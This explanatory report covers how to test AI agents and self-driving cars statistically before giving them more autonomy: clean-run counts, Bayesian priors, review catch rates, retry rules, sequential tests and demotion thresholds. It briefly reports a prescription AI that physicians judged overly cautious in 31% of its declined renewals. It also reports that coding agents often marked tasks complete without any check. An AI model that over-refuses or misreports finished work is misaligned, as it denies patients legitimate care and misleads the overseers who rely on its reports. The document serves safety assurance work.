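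The agreement names the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but gives no pass marks. Utah has been more exact in newer pilots, in which AI diagnoses and treats a few simple conditions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, those systems need at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" over hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that blocks treatment, for example if the patient is pregnant. Only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test the second requirement. If they make up 5% of 300 cases, there are 15 of them, and a perfect result rules out only miss rates above 18%.

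The system may also change after the test. Physicians judged the AI "overly cautious" in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients, but a more permissive system could make mistakes that the cautious one avoided, so the company would have to start a new count.

Patients who volunteer for an AI service may also differ from those who would use it later. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias in users". It also proposes extra safeguards for particular drugs instead of relying on the count. Before each renewal of certain blood thinners, for instance, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding and refer any patient who reports them to a physician.

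A review plan should specify a number of cases as well as a percentage, as the later phases show. If the service handles 6,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample contains 300 cases, and finding no failures in them rules out failure rates above 1%. At 500 renewals a month, the same percentage gives only 25 cases, which can rule out only rates above 11%. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a 10% sample, although the agreement requires review of every renewal. With 1,000 renewals, finding no failures in a 10% sample would rule out rates above 3%, compared with 0.3% if every renewal were reviewed.

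In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe. The published results come from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

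In July, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon. The agreement's initial term ended in October 2026, and continuing it required a new decision by the state. It is unclear whether the state has made one.

### Where counting stops being practical

Counting works for a failure rate of 1% and often for 0.1%, but it is impractical for rare disasters. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in America. By the failure-free formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day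 and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

A larger fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 250 miles a day, could cover the distance in about a year. But the company would have to put the cars on the road to collect this evidence, so the evidence can't be a condition for letting them onto the road. The same problem arises with an AI agent that might cause a disaster once in a million tasks. Ruling out a higher rate takes about three million tasks without a disaster, or 41 years at 200 tasks a day.

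Near misses provide evidence sooner than losses because they happen more often. California now collects data on hard braking and system failures as well as collisions. If an agent had 100 near misses for every serious loss, a near-miss rate below 1% would imply a loss rate below 0.01%, and 299 tasks could support that claim instead of 29,956. But somebody has to estimate the ratio from real losses, and it can change when people stop watching. Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety claims on a falling trend in disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the car. The trend can help a company plan its testing, but developers might remove the common, minor causes of takeovers and leave the rare, deadly ones.

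Simulation can supply far more cases, including ones too rare or dangerous to wait for. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. The shop could give its refund agent 3,000 invented claims, including many frauds. If the agent made no mistakes, the test would rule out failure rates above 0.1% on claims like those, but real fraudsters may try something the shop didn't think to invent.

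Zhao and colleagues offer a way to combine such evidence with a record of real work. Instead of asking assessors for a full set of probabilities for every possible failure rate, it asks how confident they were before the test that the system had met a demanding engineering goal. It then assumes the worst about everything they didn't specify. Let θ be the assessors' prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let *c* be the confidence they want afterwards that it is at most *p*. For a failure-free run, the worst case is that a good system fails at exactly ε and a bad one at just above *p*. The number of tasks is then

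*n* = ln[*c*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *c*)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − *p*)]

Suppose the shop wants 95% confidence that its agent fails on at most 0.1% of refunds, and the engineering goal was 0.01%:

| Prior confidence that the agent met the goal | Clean refunds needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The ordinary formula gives 2,995, though "confidence" has a different meaning there. Good prior evidence can save most of the testing. But as the last row shows, someone who starts out 95% sure needs no test at all, so an overconfident assessor can let an agent through the gate untested. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior figure on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be sound. Most companies don't yet have such a history for AI agents, so they should be wary of starting much above 50%.

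Prior evidence is easier to get for a simple safety mechanism than for the AI itself. Zhao and colleagues cite a subsystem that brings a car to a safe stop, which engineers might build without machine learning and check by conventional methods. The shop's equivalent is a rule in the payment software that rejects any refund above $25, whatever the agent requests. An engineer can test that rule in an afternoon, and the shop then doesn't need thousands of error-free refunds to rule out a $1,000 mistake.

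## Setting the step size by how far earlier evidence carries over

A run of 299 refunds without a failure rules out failure rates above 1% only under the conditions in which the agent handled them, and a promotion changes those conditions. People may check less, the work may get harder, or the agent may handle far more of it. Evidence transfer is how well an agent's record on one rung predicts its performance on the next. A step is too large if so little evidence transfers that the old record no longer supports promoting the agent.

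### How review hides failures

Suppose the refund agent gets 10% of its payments wrong, and an employee who reviews each payment catches 90% of the errors. Out of 1,000 payments, 100 are wrong, and the employee stops 90 of those while the other 10 go out. If the shop judged the agent by its losses, it would estimate the agent's failure rate at 1%. If the shop stopped reviewing payments, all 100 would go out, and the harm would rise tenfold even though the agent hadn't changed.

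The shop could instead review a random share *s* of the payments. The share of payments that go out wrong is then 0.10(1 − 0.9*s*). Cutting the review in four equal steps sounds cautious, but it puts the largest increase in harm first. The alternative is to choose steps that at most double the harm:

| Equal steps: share reviewed | Wrong refunds per 1,000 | Increase | Doubling steps: share reviewed | Wrong refunds per 1,000 | Increase |
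| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10 | | 100% | 10 | |
| 75% | 32.5 | 3.3 times | 89% | 20 | 2 times |
| 50% | 55 | 1.7 times | 67% | 40 | 2 times |
| 25% | 77.5 | 1.4 times | 22% | 80 | 2 times |
| 0% | 100 | 1.3 times | 0% | 100 | 1.25 times |

The doubling steps are closest together near full review, where so few errors get through that leaving even a small share of payments unreviewed raises the total sharply. When the shop reviews 89% of payments, the 111 unreviewed payments in every 1,000 produce about 11 wrong refunds, more than the 889 reviewed ones do. Below 22% review, the shop has already accepted most of the harm, so it can drop the remaining review in one step.

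The more errors reviewers catch, the more the harm observed under review understates the harm without it. Suppose each step can at most double the harm. If reviewers caught only half of the errors, ending review would double the harm, so a single step would be enough. If they caught 99%, ending review would multiply the harm by 100. That would take seven steps, and the first could release only about 1% of payments from review.

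The shop therefore needs to know its catch rate, and a small test gives only a rough estimate. If it plants 50 wrong refunds and employees catch 45, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 97%. Ending review could multiply the harm by about 5 to 30.

A gate that leads to less review has to count rejected proposals as well as incidents. An agent that gets 10% of payments wrong has a 37% chance of getting through 100 reviewed payments with no wrong payment going out. Over the same 100 payments, employees would reject about nine proposals, and the chance that they reject none is below one in 10,000. Dividing the rejection rate by the catch rate gives the agent's error rate (9% / 0.9 = 10%), and the formula then predicts the harm at any lower level of review. If employees reviewed 67% of payments, about 4% of all payments would go out wrong.

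A rejection doesn't always mean the agent made an error, though, since an employee may turn down a correct refund after misreading the policy. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss the same difficulty with safety monitors that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, that doesn't show braking was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, usually by simulation.

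This is easier for refunds, because the rejected proposal is still on file and a second employee can compare it with the policy. It is harder when an employee interrupts a live chat, since nobody knows what the agent would have written next.

Salako and Muhammad also warn against logs that record failures but not their types. In their analysis, such logs could lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors tried to use them cautiously. For the shop, paying a fraudster and refusing an honest customer are different failures, and a combined total could hide an increase in the more expensive one.

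The formula assumes that the agent's error rate stays at 10% after review ends, which may be wrong if customers start sending claims that they wouldn't have sent to a person. The first doubling step can test this assumption while a person still reviews 89% of payments. At 200 payments a day, releasing a random 11% from review produces about 670 unreviewed payments in a month. If an auditor later finds errors in 15% of those but only 10% of the reviewed proposals, the shop learns that its reviewed record was too favourable.

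Reviewers could also focus on the kinds of claims the agent most often gets wrong, instead of checking a random sample. Suppose half of the agent's errors are in damaged-goods claims, which make up a fifth of its work. Reviewing only those claims would leave 5.5% of all payments wrong, compared with 8.2% if they reviewed a random fifth.

### Carrying a record into different work

A record loses value less predictably when the tasks or conditions change. Safety standards have often treated old evidence in such cases as either fully valid or worthless. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. They consider this too strict because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record should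 still count as some evidence.

To work out how much, they use conservative Bayesian inference, the method behind the earlier formula that combined prior confidence with a failure-free run. Assessors state a few beliefs they can support. Many priors (full sets of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the test) may fit those beliefs, and the method uses the lowest confidence that any of them would give.

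*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies it to a self-driving car that has driven through autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Beforehand, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The second belief has some support, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. On these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 failure-free summer ones.

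A small calculation shows the effect of the winter evidence. The car has completed 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure. The beliefs in this table fit all of the assessor's statements and are about as unfavourable as those statements allow.

| Possibility | Belief beforehand | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Chance of the clean record | Belief × chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
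| Safe in both seasons | 70% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 89% | 0.621 |
| Safe only in winter | 10% | 0% | Just over 0.1% | 82% | 0.082 |
| Unsafe in both | 10% | Just over 0.1% | Just over 0.1% | 30% | 0.030 |
| Safe only in summer | 10% | 100% | 0.01% | 0% | 0 |

The confidence that the car is safe in summer is 0.621 divided by the total of 0.733, or 85%. Without the winter record it would be 83%. The winter driving helps by making "unsafe in both" less likely, but it does nothing to rule out "safe only in winter", because a car like that would also have a perfect winter record. So with 200 summer scenarios, no amount of winter driving would raise the confidence in this example above about 86%.

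Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also find a ceiling, but a higher one. They report that 1,000 winter scenarios raise the confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Those figures look a few points too high for a worst case, because the beliefs in the table meet all their stated conditions and give lower ones. Their exchange rate agrees better with the table, where the winter record is worth about 160 summer scenarios.

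How much the earlier evidence counts depends heavily on the assessor's confidence that the new conditions are no worse. If the assessor were 80% confident of that instead of 90%, all the doubt about summer could fall on "safe only in winter", and the winter record would add nothing. Going from winter to summer is a move to easier conditions, but a promotion on an autonomy ladder is usually a move to harder ones. When the shop raises the limit from $25 to $100, it can hardly be 90% confident that the larger claims are no more difficult, so it should expect to collect most of its evidence again.

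Salako and colleagues describe several situations that can justify a "no worse" claim, and two of them suggest ways to design a step. One is to make the test harder than the work that follows. Suppose 20% of refund requests on the next rung will be for damaged goods, and those are the ones the agent gets wrong. If the shop makes them 40% of the test, wrong refunds should be about twice as common in the test as after promotion. The "no worse" claim could still fail if the shop has misjudged which requests are hard.

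The other is to add a safeguard along with the new freedom. If the shop lets the agent pay larger refunds but also installs software that blocks a second refund on the same order, every refund the software blocks would otherwise have gone wrong. The new arrangement is then very likely to be at least as safe as the old one for the old kinds of claim. A repaired defect gives weaker support, because repairs sometimes introduce new defects. How often they have done so in similar systems is a sensible guide to how much doubt to keep.

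Waymo's robotaxis show that a long driving record can leave out a condition that matters. The company recalled 3,900 cars in June 2026 after some drove into closed construction zones on freeways, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems that scaling creates*. Waymo suspended freeway rides, updated the software and gradually brought the rides back in the summer.

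Paoletto (2026) reported in November, in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that three Waymo cars had entered an active closure on Highway 101 and that the state had barred the company from its freeways. Waymo said the incidents there involved no injuries or collisions. The state added a restriction on freeways rather than withdrawing the whole permit, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets as well (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

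Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that the company repeats its readiness analysis, which has twelve acceptance criteria, before it makes safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles. The construction-zone incidents still happened. A closure can appear overnight on a road where the cars have driven thousands of times, so even "the same freeway" may be too broad a description of the conditions that a driving record covers.

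### Growing the volume and nothing else

Evidence transfers best when the agent does more of exactly the same work. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much more of this work a clean record can support, which they call the confidence horizon. If a system has completed *T* tasks without a serious failure, the horizon is the next *kT* tasks, over which the chance of no serious failure is still at least the level the assessor requires.

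The multiplier *k* depends on how confident the assessor was beforehand that the system cannot fail in the way that matters. Let *P* be that prior confidence, and suppose that if the system can fail, it fails at some unknown rate *q*. After *T* clean tasks, the chance that the next *kT* are also clean is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)⁽¹⁺ᵏ⁾ᵀ] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ᵀ]

Since nobody knows *q*, the method uses the value that makes this chance smallest. With *T* = 100, *k* = 1 and *P* = 0.82, that value is about 0.74%, which is low enough for a faulty agent to get through the first 100 tasks without a failure nearly half the time, but high enough to make a failure in the next 100 likely. Even then, the chance that the next 100 tasks are clean is 95%.

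Each stage multiplies the total number of completed tasks by 1 + *k*, so *k* determines how many stages it takes to grow from 100 tasks to a million. The prior confidences come from Bishop and colleagues.

| *k* | Prior confidence needed for 90% | For 95% | For 99% | Stages from 100 tasks to a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 51 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 14 |
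| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 4 |

At 95%, an assessor who starts with a confidence of 0.82 can double the total at each stage and needs 14 stages. Starting at 0.92 cuts that to six, and starting at 0.93 cuts it to four. No one can judge a difference of one point, so an assessor who claims 0.93 should be able to explain why it isn't 0.90, which would require seven stages.

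The chance of completing all fourteen stages without a failure is at least 82%, not the 49% that comes from compounding the maximum 5% risk at each stage (0.95¹⁴), because the assessor is 82% confident that the agent can't fail at all. The other 18% is the chance that the agent has a hidden fault. Small stages limit how much work the agent has done, and how many copies of it are running, by the time somebody discovers the fault, but they don't remove it.

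The horizon is measured in tasks, so an expanding company uses it up quickly. Suppose a payment company runs the agent in ten shops for 30 days, with 200 refunds per shop a day and no serious failure. At *k* = 5, those 60,000 refunds support 300,000 more. That is 150 days of work for ten shops but only three days for 500 shops.

Bishop and colleagues give a similar example with vehicles at a restricted site such as a mine. Five vehicles run for two years, and then the company starts adding ten a month. The horizon immediately shrinks to about ten months. If the company instead adds three a month for the first year and then ten, the horizon never falls below about 15 months, which leaves more time to notice a problem and react.

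The idea comes partly from aviation. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) tried to explain how regulators can approve an aircraft type after perhaps 1,000 test flights when it may go on to make 100 million or more. The tests may support a prediction about the first six months with a small fleet, though not about all of those flights. Those six months then support a prediction about the next six with a larger fleet.

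All of this applies only when the volume grows and the agent and mix of tasks stay the same. If the shop doubles the number of refunds and also raises the payment limit, it can't use *k*.

The method also assumes some prior confidence that failure is impossible, which makes sense for a simple mechanism, such as a payment rule that blocks refunds above a fixed limit, but much less sense for an agent built on a language model. Bishop and colleagues allow a tiny failure rate instead of zero if it adds almost nothing to the risk over the period in question. To keep that added risk below 1% over a million tasks, the failure rate must be below about one in 100 million. If the assessor can only believe that the rate is as low as one in a million, the approximation holds for about the first 10,000 tasks, or at most seven of the 14 doublings.

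The method therefore suits serious failures that the agent should never have, such as paying money into a stranger's bank account, rather than ordinary mistakes that the shop already tolerates at a rate of 1%. A single serious failure also invalidates the calculation, because it disproves the belief the calculation depends on.

Even growth alone may bring new conditions. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for almost 30 years, expects every tenfold increase in a robotaxi fleet to turn a new set of oddities into real problems. With ten cars, he writes in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, a company mainly has to avoid hitting things. With 100, it has to deal with wet concrete, towed vehicles and blocked streets, and with 1,000, it regularly meets situations that its training data hardly covered.

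Some of those problems were there all along and only became frequent enough to notice, and the confidence horizon accounts for these. Others come from the growth itself. A dozen robotaxis stopped in the same street can hold up a fire engine, while one is only a nuisance. An agent that handles refunds for 500 shops could attract organised fraud that nobody would bother to attempt if it served only ten. A *k* of 10 exceeds Koopman's factor of ten in a single stage, so it leaves no pause to find such problems while they are still small.

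### The objection that the public carries the risk

Koopman rejects building confidence in a system by gradually exposing people to it. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argued that this puts other road users at undue risk, whether a company counts clean miles, argues that its system is "probably perfect" or releases updates in phases. The "probably perfect" argument is close to one that Bishop and colleagues had published the same year.

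The objection is strongest in the early stages, because a short clean record rules out little. A car that caused one death per million miles would be about 100 times as dangerous as American drivers, yet it would have a 90% chance of completing its first 100,000 miles without killing anyone. A company that expanded its fleet on that record would be relying almost entirely on what it believed before the test.

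Those beliefs can be badly wrong even after expensive development. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Koopman and Wagner (2020) point out in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that even extensive testing beforehand doesn't fully solve the problem. They imagine a developer that has collected data from 100 million miles of driving. An event that occurs once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from that data. If there are 1,000 different events like this, about 370 will be missing, and the car will meet one of them roughly every 270,000 miles, even though each is extremely rare.

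Relying on earlier experience also assumes that nothing changes. Koopman (2025) writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, that every software update and every change in the environment could invalidate that experience. On a strict reading, a car that receives weekly updates would have to restart its count of experience from zero every week.

Bishop and colleagues accept much of this. They limit the method to systems that do a well-understood job in a controlled environment and, for cars on public roads, to the first short period of operation. They say a company that updates its system often can still use its earlier record if it convincingly shows that each change leaves the system at least as safe. This relies on the same "no worse" claim, which has the same weakness if confidence in it is low.

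Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees with Koopman that the assumptions are normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a test of the best case. If a company's evidence would be too weak even if nothing changed, it is certainly too weak in reality. He finds this useful because people still claim high levels of safety on far too little evidence. Used this way, *k* sets an upper limit on how fast to expand, but staying below it doesn't show that the expansion is safe.

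Koopman's alternative is to build confidence in the safety case's argument rather than in the mileage. In a paper with Wagner, he suggests how this could work. Before any pilot, the developer needs evidence that the system can be expected to be safe enough, including sound engineering and as much testing as practicable. During the pilot, the developer measures whether the argument's assumptions hold and investigates near misses and mishaps that a human operator prevented, rather than waiting for losses.

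In the shop, the argument might be that the software blocks duplicate refunds, the agent refers suspicious claims to an employee, and employees catch 90% of the remaining errors. If employees turned out to catch only 60%, the shop would stop expanding the agent's autonomy even if it hadn't yet lost any money, whereas it would have continued if it had only counted clean refunds.

Koopman and Wagner's approach also exposes the public to some risk. They accept that some uncertainty will remain when the first cars go into service, and that only operation at full scale can resolve it. They differ from Bishop and colleagues mainly in how much they require before deployment and in what would make them stop it.

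How much the objection matters for an AI agent depends on who an early failure harms and whether anyone can undo the harm. When the refund agent overpays, the shop loses its own money, a risk it chose to take. If the agent refuses a valid claim, the customer can appeal. The shop can therefore reasonably increase the agent's volume in stages, even with modest prior confidence.

An agent that renews prescriptions can harm a patient who cannot judge its track record. For work like this, it is safer to increase the volume of decisions first, while a person still checks each one, and to reduce the checking only after the record is long. Because reviewers keep most errors from affecting outcomes, the record is useful only if it includes everything they rejected.

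## Writing the rules for promotion, retesting and demotion

Once an organization has chosen its autonomy levels and worked out how much evidence each one needs, it still has to write the rules for moving an agent between them. These rules must state what the agent has to show, who approves a promotion, what happens after a failed test, and what leads to demotion. Two proposals from 2026 cover much of this, though nobody has yet used either to move an agent through its levels.

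### The Digital Apprentice and Soei

The Digital Apprentice, by Weber and Taneja, puts each of an agent's skills in one of four states:

| State | What the agent may do | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observe-only | Watch people work and form hypotheses | Discusses those hypotheses with the agent |
| Sandbox | Write isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Produce work meant for use | Approves each piece before it has any outside effect |
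| Autonomous | Carry out the skill alone | Steps in only for exceptions |

A skill enters the sandbox once a person authorises it after a period of observation. Both later promotions use the same test, described earlier, even though the second is a much larger step because it ends approval altogether. The test requires the correction rate to be below a ceiling and lower than it was three blocks before.

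Requiring the correction rate to fall also holds back agents that already need little or no correction. Weber and Taneja don't specify the block length or the ceiling, so this example assumes blocks of 50 outputs and a ceiling of 4%. An agent that needs correction 10% of the time has about a 10% chance of meeting both conditions in any one block, and about a 65% chance of meeting them at least once in ten blocks. An agent with a steady rate of 1% meets them in only 27% of blocks, because its measured rate usually stays the same or rises slightly from one block to the next. An agent that never needs correction can't be promoted at all, because its rate can't fall below zero.

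Longer blocks would work better. If each block had 200 outputs, with the same ceiling and no requirement that the rate fall, the 10% agent would pass about one block in 700 and the 1% agent would pass almost every block.

The pilot provides no evidence on this, because it measured only output quality, which a language model scored from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.957 after the system had learned a professional's methods, fell to 0.930 when the topic changed, and returned to 0.957 after the system switched technique. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals.

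*Soei* requires different evidence for each promotion, which suits a system whose levels involve different work. Before a coding agent may hand back edits without step-by-step approval, every claim that a task is finished must have proof or carry a warning. Before it may run several sessions that build on each other, at least 95% of those claims must have proof. To merge and deploy unattended, it also needs a signed record of where each change came from and a good score on tasks with known answers.

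Current practice is far below the 95% target. In 45 sessions by one developer, only 42% of the to-dos that agents marked complete after editing code had any check between the edit and the claim. The prototype also records only that a check ran, so a failed test counts as proof. Anyone who adopts these gates would first have to make the prototype record whether the check passed.

### More gates, and more attempts at one gate

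If each gate has a 5% chance of passing an agent that isn't ready, adding gates doesn't raise the overall chance of a false promotion, provided the agent takes them in order and stops at its first failure. Statisticians call this fixed-sequence testing. *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) explains that each test can use the full 5%, and the chance of any false positive in the whole sequence still stays at 5%.

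Suppose the refund agent is good enough for the first two gates but not for the third. The first false promotion can only happen at gate 3, where the agent has at most a 5% chance of passing. If it fails there, it never reaches gates 4 and 5, so its chance of being falsely promoted at any gate is at most 5%. The same limit holds for any number of gates, as long as the agent doesn't change on the way up.

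This protection applies to one ladder at a time. If the agent is unready on ten ladders and takes a test on each, the chance of at least one false promotion is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the results are independent). A shop that wanted to limit that chance to 5% could allow each ladder 0.5%.

Extra gates hold back good agents. An agent with a 0.1% failure rate has a 74% chance of passing the failure-free test for a 1% limit, but only a 22% chance of passing five such tests in a row. Its chance of passing all five rises to 88% if each is the longer test that allows two failures.

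Under strict fixed-sequence testing, an agent that fails once never gets another test. Few companies would accept that, so they allow retries, and retries do add false promotions. With *k* independent attempts at a gate, each with a chance α of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. The table gives this chance for an agent exactly at the limit:

| Attempts | Each at 5% | Each at 1% | First at 2.5%, then half as much each time |
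| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 2% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 4.9% |

The worst version resets the count to zero after each mistake and promotes the agent whenever the count reaches 299. This is less strict than it looks, because the agent gets unlimited attempts. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong will reach 299 after about 1,900 refunds on average, which takes less than ten days at 200 a day. It has about a 97% chance of getting there within a month.

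### Allowing a retry without weakening the gate

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts, as the US medical licensing exam does. ECFMG's *Reminder* explains that candidates had six attempts at each part until July 2021 and have had four since then, and that unfinished attempts count. According to USMLE, the committee that made the change had seen evidence that people who needed more than four attempts seldom went on to get a licence.

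Counting unfinished attempts matters for agents too, because otherwise a team could abandon any test that started badly. But limiting the number of attempts still leaves a good deal of risk. An unready agent with a 5% chance of passing each attempt has a 19% chance of passing at least one of four.

A stricter threshold lowers that risk but requires more testing. If the shop allows five attempts at 1% risk each, the total risk stays just under 5%, and each attempt takes 459 clean refunds instead of 299. If it doesn't want to limit the number of attempts, it can start at 2.5% and halve the allowed risk each time. The agent then needs 368 clean refunds on its first attempt, 437 on its second and 505 on its third, and the total risk never reaches 5%.

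The third remedy is a sequential test, which allows the shop to look at the results after every task. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes the problem it solves: a team watches a reliability dashboard and ships the agent when the number looks good, which makes the usual error calculation invalid. The sequential test gives the agent a score that starts at 1. After each task, the score is multiplied by

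1 + λ(*y* − *p*₀)

where *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *p*₀ is the success rate the agent has to beat, and λ is the size of a bet that the agent will succeed. If the agent's true success rate is *p*₀ or lower, its score doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

For a 1% failure limit, *p*₀ is 0.99. If the shop hopes for an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks, the best λ is about 0.91. Each correct refund then raises the score by 0.91%, and each wrong one divides it by ten. The agent passes after 332 refunds with no mistakes, 587 with one or 842 with two. A mistake delays the agent, but nobody has to restart the test. The ordinary failure-free run is the extreme case of the same test, in which the agent bets its whole score on every refund, so it loses everything at the first mistake and reaches 20 after 299 correct refunds in a row.

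The choice of λ affects how quickly good agents pass but not the 5% guarantee. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* checked this by simulating 8,000 systems exactly at the limit with each of six bets, and at most 4.7% ever passed with any bet.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes that scores like these from different times can be multiplied together, so the shop could continue a record after a pause. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the guarantee to auditors who choose their next test cases based on earlier results. *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* (2013) combines sequential sampling with tests taken in a fixed order, as a ladder with several gates requires.

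Sequential tests don't solve the problem of similar tasks, though. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives the example of a system whose first result is decided by a coin toss and whose later results all match it. The system succeeds half the time on average, but a test that should pass it at most 5% of the time passes it 50% of the time. So the shop still has to count claims from one failed delivery as a single task.

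### Why demotion needs its own threshold

A promotion test can't detect later failures, so the shop needs a separate rule based on recent work. In another check, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* followed a system's pass on the sequential test with 340 failures in a row. The system kept its certificate, as the mathematics requires, because the certificate only records that the score once reached the threshold.

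If that rule used the same threshold as promotion, ordinary luck would keep moving the agent up and down. Suppose the agent handles 200 refunds a day, employees check them all in the evening, and the shop promotes agents whose correction rate is 2% or lower. The table shows how often two possible demotion rules would act:

| True correction rate | Demoted on a given day if the rate exceeds 2% | Demoted on a given day if the rate exceeds 5% |
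| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 37% | 0.3% |
| 4% | 90% | 18% |
| 8% | Almost 100% | 93% |

With the 5% threshold, an agent that stays at 2% loses its rung about once in 400 days, while one that suddenly gets much worse usually loses it the same evening. But an agent at 4%, twice the shop's limit for promotion, keeps its rung for five or six days on average. The shop could shorten that by adding a second rule based on a whole week's refunds.

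Demotion should be faster than promotion and need less proof, even though its threshold is looser, because a mistaken demotion wastes some staff time while a missed one can cost money every day. Weber and Taneja let software demote a skill without waiting for a person, but require the full promotion test and a new authorisation before the skill can go back up. One serious failure, such as a payment to a stranger's account, should be enough for demotion.

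The rule must also cover actions already under way. Shajari gives the example of an approved trade that is still in a queue when the agent's limits tighten. He numbers each version of the agent's permissions, so the software that carries out the trade can reject it if it was approved under an old version. Without a similar check, the refund agent could be demoted at six in the evening and its queued payments could still go out overnight.

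After a demotion, somebody has to find out why the correction rate rose. Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes: the agent got worse, the professional now works differently, or the scoring criteria changed. Going back to an earlier version is warranted only if the agent got worse. If the shop has just introduced a stricter refund policy, it should update the agent's instructions and test the agent against the new policy.

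### Planting errors to test the reviewers

All these rules depend on people noticing mistakes. If an agent gets 10% of its work wrong and the share of those mistakes that reviewers catch drops from 90% to 40%, the correction rate falls from 9% to 4%. The agent is no better, but it now meets the Digital Apprentice's requirement for a falling correction rate.

A catch rate of 40% is realistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. When the fault passed the automatic checks, participants found and fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

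Asking reviewers whether they are paying attention is therefore of little use. Better displays don't necessarily help either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking an agent's work. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

When an agent makes fewer errors, its reviewers can also become worse at catching them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment on rare targets, in which people searched images for a target that appeared in either 50% or 1% of them. They missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that radiologists and airport security officers show a similar pattern. Reading refund claims is a different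 task, but a reviewer who has seen 500 correct refunds in a row probably expects the next one to be correct too.

Airports deal with this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The software then reveals to the screener that the weapon was fake, and keeps a score. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners who fall below the standard in a month must take more training.

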